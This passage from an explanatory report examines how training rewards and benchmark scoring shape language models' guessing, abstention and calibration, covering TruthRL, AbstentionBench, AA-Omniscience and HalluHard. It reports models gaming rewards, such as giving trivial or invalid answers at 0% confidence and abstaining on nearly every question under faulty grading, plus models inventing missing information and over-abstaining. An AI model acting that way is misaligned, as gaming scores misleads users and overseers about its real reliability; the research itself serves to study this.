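Some other calibration rewards lack this second property. When Damani and colleagues dropped the leading c and rewarded calibration alone, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy and calibration error were both zero, as they were for the always-wrong model that Kalai and colleagues used as a counterexample.

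A logarithmic penalty has a similar weakness even when the reward includes c. At p = 0.3, an answer given with accurate confidence earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. In a small guessing game, a model trained with this penalty learned to give an invalid answer almost every time. It did not do this on real questions, where its accuracy fell by only a few points.

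In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often could not find the answer. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems and repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models. Each time, they trained a control copy with the binary reward. The table gives ECE on the kind of task used in training and on five or six other question sets.

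| Model and training task | Trained task: before | Binary reward | Calibration reward | Other tasks: before | Binary reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

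The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. On the trained tasks, the two copies were always within one percentage point of each other (62.1% against 63.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA). The reward also improved discrimination. The binary copy of Qwen2.5-7B stated confidence close to 100% for nearly every HotpotQA answer and had an AUROC of 0.50, while the copy trained with the calibration reward reached 0.69.

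The comparison slightly favours the calibration reward, because the binary copy was not trained to state percentages. But prompting the binary copy to reason about its uncertainty first lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

These results are better evidence that a new reward can teach calibration than that the binary reward damages it. All the models were overconfident before this training, and the binary reward mostly left that overconfidence in place. On other tasks, it raised ECE by at most 0.06 and made no difference for OLMo-2. On the trained task, ECE usually fell because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high.

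The improvement carried over to other tasks, but unevenly. Among copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA, the one trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA, against 0.38 for the one trained with the binary reward. On SimpleQA the figures were 0.34 and 0.88. On CommonsenseQA, an easy multiple-choice set on which both copies got about 91% right, the calibration reward made ECE worse, at 0.30 against 0.09. The copy trained with the binary reward stated nearly 100% confidence, which was close to its accuracy on these questions, while the copy trained with the calibration reward stated too little confidence. The calibration reward still gave a higher AUROC, at 0.73 against 0.50.

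This training does not by itself reduce the number of false answers, because the model never abstains. Both copies of the model answered about 88% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly. The training helps only if a user or program discards the answers with low confidence percentages.

### A reward for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) from Meta and two American universities trained a model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which is an error penalty of L = 1. A control copy of the model got +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know".

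The training method, GRPO, groups responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If a group contains two abstentions and two wrong answers, the binary reward gives all four −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.5, so the abstentions become more likely and the errors less likely.

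If the group instead contains two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average three-way reward is +0.25, and the abstention becomes less likely. An abstention scores above the average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the 50% threshold that L = 1 implies. Under the binary reward, an abstention can never score above the average, and it scores below the average if any response in the group is right.

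*TruthRL* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. It also varied the reward r for abstaining. If the chance of being right is q, answering has an expected reward of 2q − 1, so it is better than abstaining when q > (1 + r)/2. The table gives the Llama model's results on CRAG with retrieved documents, in percent. The thresholds, the shares of correct answers in some rows and the scores at L = 3 are derived from the published figures.

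| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 | −81.7 |
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 | −58.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Copies of the model trained with higher thresholds abstain more and make fewer errors. Only the reward differs between the copies, so this is the most direct evidence that the score determines how much a model guesses.

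The abstract of *TruthRL* reports that training reduced the model's hallucination rate from 43.5% to 19.4%. The copy trained with a binary reward had a rate of 39.5%, but its accuracy was 3.7 points higher than the TruthRL model's. The paper also concludes that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but that conclusion is based on the score at L = 1, which that reward is designed to maximize. At L = 3, the copy trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining does better.

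The harm from the binary reward was clearest when the Llama model had no documents and had to answer from memory. Training with this reward reduced abstentions from 15.4% to zero, but correct answers rose by only 2.7 percentage points, while wrong answers rose by 12.7. With the three-way reward, the model answered 38.7% of questions correctly and 16.3% incorrectly, and abstained on 45.0%.

On three question sets that the models had not trained on, the binary copy with documents averaged 49.5% right and 50.4% wrong, and the three-way copy averaged 40.3% right and 18.6% wrong. The three-way copy had therefore learned something general about when to abstain, but its accuracy was nine points lower than the binary copy's, compared with four points lower on CRAG.

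Errors on GSM8k's school mathematics problems also fell, from 16.3% before training to 12.7% after. The paper gives no GSM8k result for the copy trained on binary scores, so the penalty may not be the reason. A model trained instead to imitate "I don't know" on questions it could not answer abstained on 91.3% of GSM8k, although the untrained model got 83% of it right.

Grading errors also matter more in training than in testing. When the researchers replaced their grader model with simple matching rules, the Llama model learned to abstain on almost every question. It answered 3.6% of CRAG questions incorrectly and none correctly. The rules probably rejected many correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which would have made abstaining score better than answering.

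### Training for more than one threshold

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that, with fixed penalties, a developer who wants a different threshold generally has to retrain the model. The paper instead trains a model to meet explicit confidence targets, and reports competitive calibration with general abilities largely intact. The method is the training counterpart of the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA.

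A fixed penalty also teaches a model little about how confident to be away from the penalty's threshold. Damani and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error, which taught it only whether its chance of being right was above 50%. When they then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence as a percentage, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.37 for the copy trained with the binary reward and 0.03 for the copy trained with the calibration reward.

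Some groups set a different abstention reward for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that use search tools, first estimates the model's chance p of answering each training question correctly. Abstaining then earns 1 − p, before some adjustments. For a question with p = 0.8, answering earns 0.8 on average and abstaining earns 0.2. For one with p = 0.1, answering earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns 0.9. Answering still earns more on average only when p is above 50%, but the gap between the two rewards is larger than it would be if every abstention earned 0.5.

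The same method adds a penalty to stop the model from abstaining on everything. A model trained with GRPO has difficulty recovering once it does this, because if every response in a group is an abstention, they all get the same reward, so none scores above the group average. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse.

Two other papers from 2026 report results consistent with *TruthRL*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* found, across several models and datasets, that changing the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. *Abstain-R1* rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for explaining what was wrong with them. According to the paper, this training helped more than using a larger model, without reducing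 performance on answerable questions.

### How training for reasoning affected abstention

Developers often train reasoning models with binary rewards on mathematics and code problems. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how training for reasoning affects abstention. Their benchmark has more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, drawn from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some lack necessary information, such as a question that asks for a dog's dose of medicine and gives the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

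The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains. In SimpleQA, by contrast, every question has an answer, but the model may not know it. A small grader model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, judged whether each response was an abstention.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they came from: a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, the fields they were trained in. When information was missing, they often made it up. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

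This figure is weaker evidence against binary rewards than it may seem, because both reasoning models were trained to imitate the written reasoning of stronger models, not directly with a binary reward. They may have acquired a tendency to always answer from a teacher model that learned it through such rewards, but the comparison cannot separate that from other effects of imitation.

Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage of post-training. For most kinds of question, abstention rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during preference training. It then fell in the last stage, which rewarded the model for verifiably correct answers to mathematics problems and for verifiably following instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter version. The last stage also used different training data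 from the earlier ones, so the reward may not fully explain the fall. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

### Confident raters and false recognition

People who rate responses may prefer confident ones, and reward models trained on their ratings may then score confident responses higher. *TIAR* (2026) asserts, as background rather than as a result, that training on human feedback makes responses sound confident at the expense of accuracy. Leng and colleagues' finding about reward models and the miscalibration of Mistral-7B after preference training, both covered in the section on MMLU, are better evidence.

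The Tülu 3 results suggest that preference training explains confident wording better than it explains guessing. If preference training were the main cause of guessing, abstention should have fallen during that stage, but it mostly rose. A model can learn from raters to sound sure when it answers and still decline more questions. Other preference data might have a different effect, depending on how often raters chose a refusal over an answer.

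A model may also guess because it fails to detect that it lacks the answer. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced the internal features that affect whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about people. By default the model tended to decline, but features that respond to familiar names suppressed that tendency. When the researchers activated such features on a question about an invented person, the model made up an answer. The same could happen without intervention if a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. The model would then guess even if its training had penalized errors.

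Some evidence suggests that models often have the information they need to abstain but do not act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their two models expressed more uncertainty in their written reasoning than in their final answers. In *TruthRL*, on a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the copy trained on binary scores answered nearly all of them wrongly, while the copy trained on three-way scores abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the other 15.5%.

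The *TruthRL* result favours the grading explanation, but not conclusively, because the penalty may also have made the model better at recognising what it does not know. Researchers could check by measuring the familiarity signals in both copies of the model. If the signals were the same and only the behaviour differed, the reward would have changed the decision to answer. If the remaining errors were mostly on questions that falsely produced a strong familiarity signal, they would come from failed recognition, and a larger penalty would do little to reduce them.

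To isolate the effect of raters, researchers could train two copies of a model with a binary reward and two with one that penalises wrong answers, and give one copy in each pair preference training. If raters cause guessing, preference training should increase it under both rewards. If raters affect only the wording, the copies with preference training should sound more certain but abstain about as often as those without it.

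### Three causal claims

The argument about accuracy grading combines three claims: that binary rewards in training cause models to guess, that public benchmarks lead developers to choose models that guess, and that reforming the benchmarks would reduce hallucination in deployed systems. The evidence for these claims differs greatly.

There is good evidence that binary rewards make models guess, at least for open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *TruthRL*, abstention nearly vanished under the binary reward and grew steadily as the reward for abstaining increased. The Tülu 3 results are consistent with this. *KARL* (2026) treats the tendency of standard correctness rewards to make models more confident and less likely to abstain as an established finding. The three-way reward also reduced the error rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG from 26.4% to 17.3%, but that comparison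 doesn't include a copy trained with the binary reward.

None of these experiments tests whether benchmarks lead developers to choose models that guess, but they do show how much accuracy a developer would give up by choosing a model that guesses less. On CRAG, an accuracy leaderboard would rank the binary copy of the Llama model 3.7 points above the three-way copy, although the binary copy makes twice as many errors. Binary rewards are also convenient, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem automatically. Kirichenko and colleagues note that reasoning research has concentrated on fields where correctness can serve directly as a reward. If convenience is the main reason developers use binary rewards, they could keep training models to guess even after the leaderboards changed.

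Accuracy scores did not determine the decision to release GPT-5-mini, but that is only one case. Better evidence would come from developers' records of the models they rejected, or from comparing abstention rates across many developers' models before and after a major leaderboard began to penalise errors.

The claim that benchmark reform would reduce hallucination in deployed systems has the least support. It depends on the other two claims, and also on developers responding with models that abstain when they should in ordinary use. The training experiments partly support this last assumption, since the improvements carried over to new question sets. But nearly all of those sets have short answers that a judge can check against a reference, whereas users often ask for long texts containing many claims, and nobody tells the model how serious an error would be.

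Developers can also reduce guessing before the benchmarks change. Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question) describing when the model should not give a definite answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often on unanswerable questions, and the share of their abstentions that were mistaken did not rise significantly.

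## AA-Omniscience: a public ranking that subtracts wrong answers

Users often choose a language model with the help of public rankings. On 16 November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks these models, launched AA-Omniscience, a ranking that subtracts wrong answers. At launch it compared 36 models on 6,000 short-answer questions. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the net score per hundred questions and runs from −100 to 100.

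### How the questions are written and graded

People wrote SimpleQA's questions, whereas *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a mostly automatic process in which people only review the results. An agent built on GPT-5 takes facts from authoritative publications, turns them into questions, and revises or drops the faulty ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed because the question tested knowledge of a source rather than of the topic.

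The company also tried the questions on models from several developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. Whether a model scores above or below zero therefore depends on the choice of questions, and a model that scores below zero may still be right most of the time in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording may favour GPT-5 models, since GPT-5 wrote it. All the questions are in English.

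Models answer from memory, without tools. The prompt instructs them to give only the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, without specifying how much better. Under the index's scoring, answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%, but the instruction would fit any penalty above zero. The rubric is therefore only partly open, in Kalai and colleagues' terms.

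A grader model gives each response one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the reference answer is 24.8.

| Grade | Example response | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | +1 |
| Partially correct | 25 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | −1 |
| Not attempted | Not certain without checking a source | 0 |

The grader's instructions are more lenient than SimpleQA's toward one kind of hedged answer. In one example, a model answers that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment, then suggests two people, one of whom is correct. This counts as not attempted, so a guess that follows an admission of ignorance does not affect the model's score, whether or not it is right.

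With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the index is

Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

### What the hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which Jackson and colleagues define as

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The denominator contains every response that was not correct. The rate is meant to show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one.

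News reports don't always describe it this way. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* calls it the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts, which would be 100% for every model if taken literally. The article gives Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead after the launch, an accuracy of 53%, a hallucination rate of 88% and an index of 13. Simple arithmetic shows which definition fits:

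- If 88% were the share of all questions that the model got wrong, its right and wrong answers would add up to 141%.
- If 88% of the answers it gave were wrong, its correct answers (53% of the questions) would be the other 12%, so it would have given more than four answers per question.
- If 88% of the 47% of responses that were not correct were wrong, it got about 41% of the questions wrong. The index is then 53 − 41 = 12, which agrees with 13 after rounding.

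The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. The shares of wrong answers, the accuracy of the answers given (leaving out partially correct ones) and the approximate index values are calculated from published figures. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Accuracy of answers given | Index |
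|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 88% | 56% | 13 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 54% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% | about −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate, but the answers it gives are the least likely to be right. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest rate and the most reliable answers. The rate mostly reflects how readily a model declines to answer, so the fifth column is a better guide to whether to believe an answer.

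A model can lower its hallucination rate even by declining questions at random, without judging which ones it would get wrong. Suppose it would get 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong if it answered them all. Its hallucination rate would be 100% and its index −20. If it declines 60 questions picked at random, it gets 16 right and 24 wrong, so its rate falls to 24/84, or 29%, and its index rises to −8.

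Those figures are close to Haiku's, but Haiku was probably not declining at random. If it had been, it would have been able to answer about 40% of the questions correctly, as many as the most accurate models at launch. That would be surprising for the smallest model in its family.

The rate is more informative when two models have similar accuracy. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models to describe entities from a knowledge graph. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference description for 38.8% of the entities, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. Models can also abstain too often. In the same test, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that do not exist, found that models that often abstained on these also tended to abstain more on real ones.

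### Refusing every question

A model that declines every question has no wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 0%, the best possible. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its index of 0 would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models at launch. They add that every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

They suggest a later version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the threshold to one third. Every model in the table would then score above zero, including GPT-5 (high) at about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku at about 5.

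The index may not need this change. If a wrong answer harms a user as much as a right answer helps, a model that is wrong more often than right does more harm than good and should score below one that never answers. The hallucination rate has a more serious problem. It does not penalize a model for leaving questions unanswered, so a model can reach a perfect rate by answering none.

### From launch to version 1.1

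At launch, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had an index above zero. The choice of the 6,000 questions alone gives the index a standard error of about one point, so Grok 4 could as easily have scored just below zero. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Among models with published sizes, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

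Scores rose quickly after that. Gemini 3 Pro reached 13, and in early 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, according to Artificial Analysis. The company replaced the grader twice, first with Gemini 3 Flash Preview when Google withdrew the original, then with GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the August update, which also changed the graders of two other tests, moved most models by less than a point on its general ranking.

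Version 1.1 followed in October 2026, with 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. It also renamed the index "Net Score". Most models score lower on the new set, so comparing an old score of 13 with a higher new score probably understates the improvement.

In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%. Carbon's lead was in net score, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes it in its headline as the model least likely to hallucinate. Argon must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly,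 because a higher accuracy at its hallucination rate would have put it in the top three.

The published figures imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. An accuracy ranking would put Fable 5.1 nine points ahead. Their scores tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.5, so Fable 5.1 is the better choice only for someone who would accept an answer with roughly a one-in-three chance of being right. At a penalty of L = 9, Carbon would still score about +17 and Fable 5.1 about −130.

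These results are mixed evidence on whether rankings change what developers release. Google's hallucination rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% and 11% for the two Gemini 4 models, as we would expect if Google had responded to rankings that penalise errors. But the figures for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most accurate model, imply a rate of about 69%, well above the 48% of Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier. The two versions use different questions, and Google may have had other reasons to make its models more cautious.

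### A twentieth of the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis also publishes a general ranking, the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. In January 2026, the company added AA-Omniscience to the index and dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro. This was close to what Kalai and colleagues had asked for, which was to change a main ranking rather than add another separate hallucination test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 12% from June 2026 and 15% from September.

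The Intelligence Index does not use the net score, though. Accuracy counts for 10% of the total, and 100% minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Splitting the test this way has an odd effect. Take a model that gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong and declines 10, roughly as Fable 5.1 did. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 68.75%, so it contributes

0.10 × 68 + 0.05 × 31.25 = 8.36 points.

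Now suppose it answers one of the ten declined questions correctly. Its accuracy rises to 69%, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 22/31 or 70.97%, because there are fewer responses left in the denominator. Its contribution becomes

0.10 × 69 + 0.05 × 29.03 = 8.35 points.

The model's score fell slightly even though it gave one more right answer and no additional wrong ones. Its net score would have risen by a full point.

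A general rule for when a guess pays follows from the same weights. Let c be the model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, both as fractions, and let q be its chance of being right on one more question out of a large number N. If it guesses instead of declining, its accuracy rises by q/N on average, and its hallucination rate rises by about

[(1 − q) + hq] / [N(1 − c)].

Accuracy has twice the weight, so the guess pays when

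2q > [(1 − q) + hq] / (1 − c), which gives q > 1 / (3 − 2c − h).

The threshold is 33% for a model that has declined everything so far and about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Calculated from rounded figures, Fable 5.1's threshold is above 100%, so even an answer that is certain to be correct would not help it on this measure. The net score has a threshold of 50% for every model, so it is the better guide to when a model should answer.

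Other parts of the Intelligence Index still use accuracy alone. HLE-Diamond, a revised selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, makes up 10% of the index. Models are prompted to give a confidence percentage with each answer, but the percentage doesn't affect their score.

Developers advertise the combined score. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google's own benchmark results for Carbon included an Intelligence Index score of 59, the highest of any model, and a separate test for unsupported claims. Some developers also publish abstention rates, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 on SimpleQA. An outside ranking has the advantage of treating all models alike. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report on that model, thezvi complains that Google compared Argon with one older model on some measures and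 another on others, so that Argon always came out ahead.

### Long answers with citations

The answer to an AA-Omniscience question is a name, a date or a number. But people often ask assistants for explanations that contain many claims, and then ask follow-up questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models on such conversations in *HalluHard*. They prepared 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model wrote a follow-up question after each of the first two responses, so every conversation had three turns.

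Models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A judge built on GPT-5-mini picked out claims, searched the web for the cited sources and read the full text where it could, including PDF files. It marked a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support the claim. In one example of an unsupported claim, a model cited the SimpleQA paper as evidence that SimpleQA covers facts that change over time, but SimpleQA requires answers that stay the same.

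For programming, the judge marked a whole response as a hallucination if it used a package, function or argument that does not exist. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of the other three fields and checked up to five claims per response. The table gives some of the hallucination rates they measured, in percent.

| Model | Average | Programming | Legal | Medical | Research |
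|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, web search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |

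Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at launch, but it has the highest rate in this table, partly because *HalluHard* defines the rate differently. Outside programming, *HalluHard* divides the number of false or unsupported claims by the number of claims a model makes, so declining a question does not directly lower the rate. The request for cited explanations probably also discouraged models from declining. Models abstained much more when Fan and colleagues asked short questions.

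Web search mostly stopped models from inventing sources, but they still often made claims their sources did not support. On research questions, search reduced the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with thinking, the share of unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

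Mistakes also carried over from one turn to the next, and hallucination rates changed during the conversation, neither of which a test of single questions can show. In the three fields with citations, the rates tended to rise, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response appeared again later. In programming, the rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

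The judge agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about whether a reference was correct and 87.9% of decisions about its content, but this check covered only about 120 claims from ten responses on research questions. An unsupported claim may still be true, since a model can state a fact correctly and cite the wrong paper for it. The rates therefore measure how reliable the citations are, and the share of false statements may be lower.

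Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to see when models abstain. Some were about invented artworks and research papers, and others were about real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave wrong answers more often on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough traces in the training data to encourage a guess but not enough to answer correctly. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress a model's tendency to decline.

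### Wrong answers without a hedge

An answer's wording can also tell a user how far to trust it, but AA-Omniscience cannot test this because it asks for only the bare answer. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, examined whether models hedge their wrong answers without being asked how sure they are. They asked five open models 142 questions, mostly from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU, in two forms each. One was complete, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" The other left out what the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" Human raters judged whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

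| Outcome | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Net score | +21.4 | −2.7 |

The sensible response to an incomplete question is usually to ask what the user means. The models did so about a third of the time and otherwise picked an interpretation and answered. Only 27 of those 471 answers included a note about what was missing or what the model had assumed.

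Over both forms, models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. Discarding every hedged answer would have removed about 200 of 1,169 answers and lowered the error rate only from 44% to 40%.

The set-up may partly explain why hedges are missing. Binary grading does not explain it, because it ignores hedges. The system prompt specified accurate and concise answers, which leaves little room for expressions of doubt, and the raters counted weak qualifiers such as "likely" as unhedged. The questions from TruthfulQA also tend to lead to confident errors. The study included no closed models.

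Sadi and colleagues also found a problem in their own grading. The two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both judged for correctness, but both marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Before the analysis, the researchers reviewed 468 responses with the help of an AI assistant and reclassified 247 as abstentions. Without that correction, the models would have been penalised for reasonable requests for clarification.
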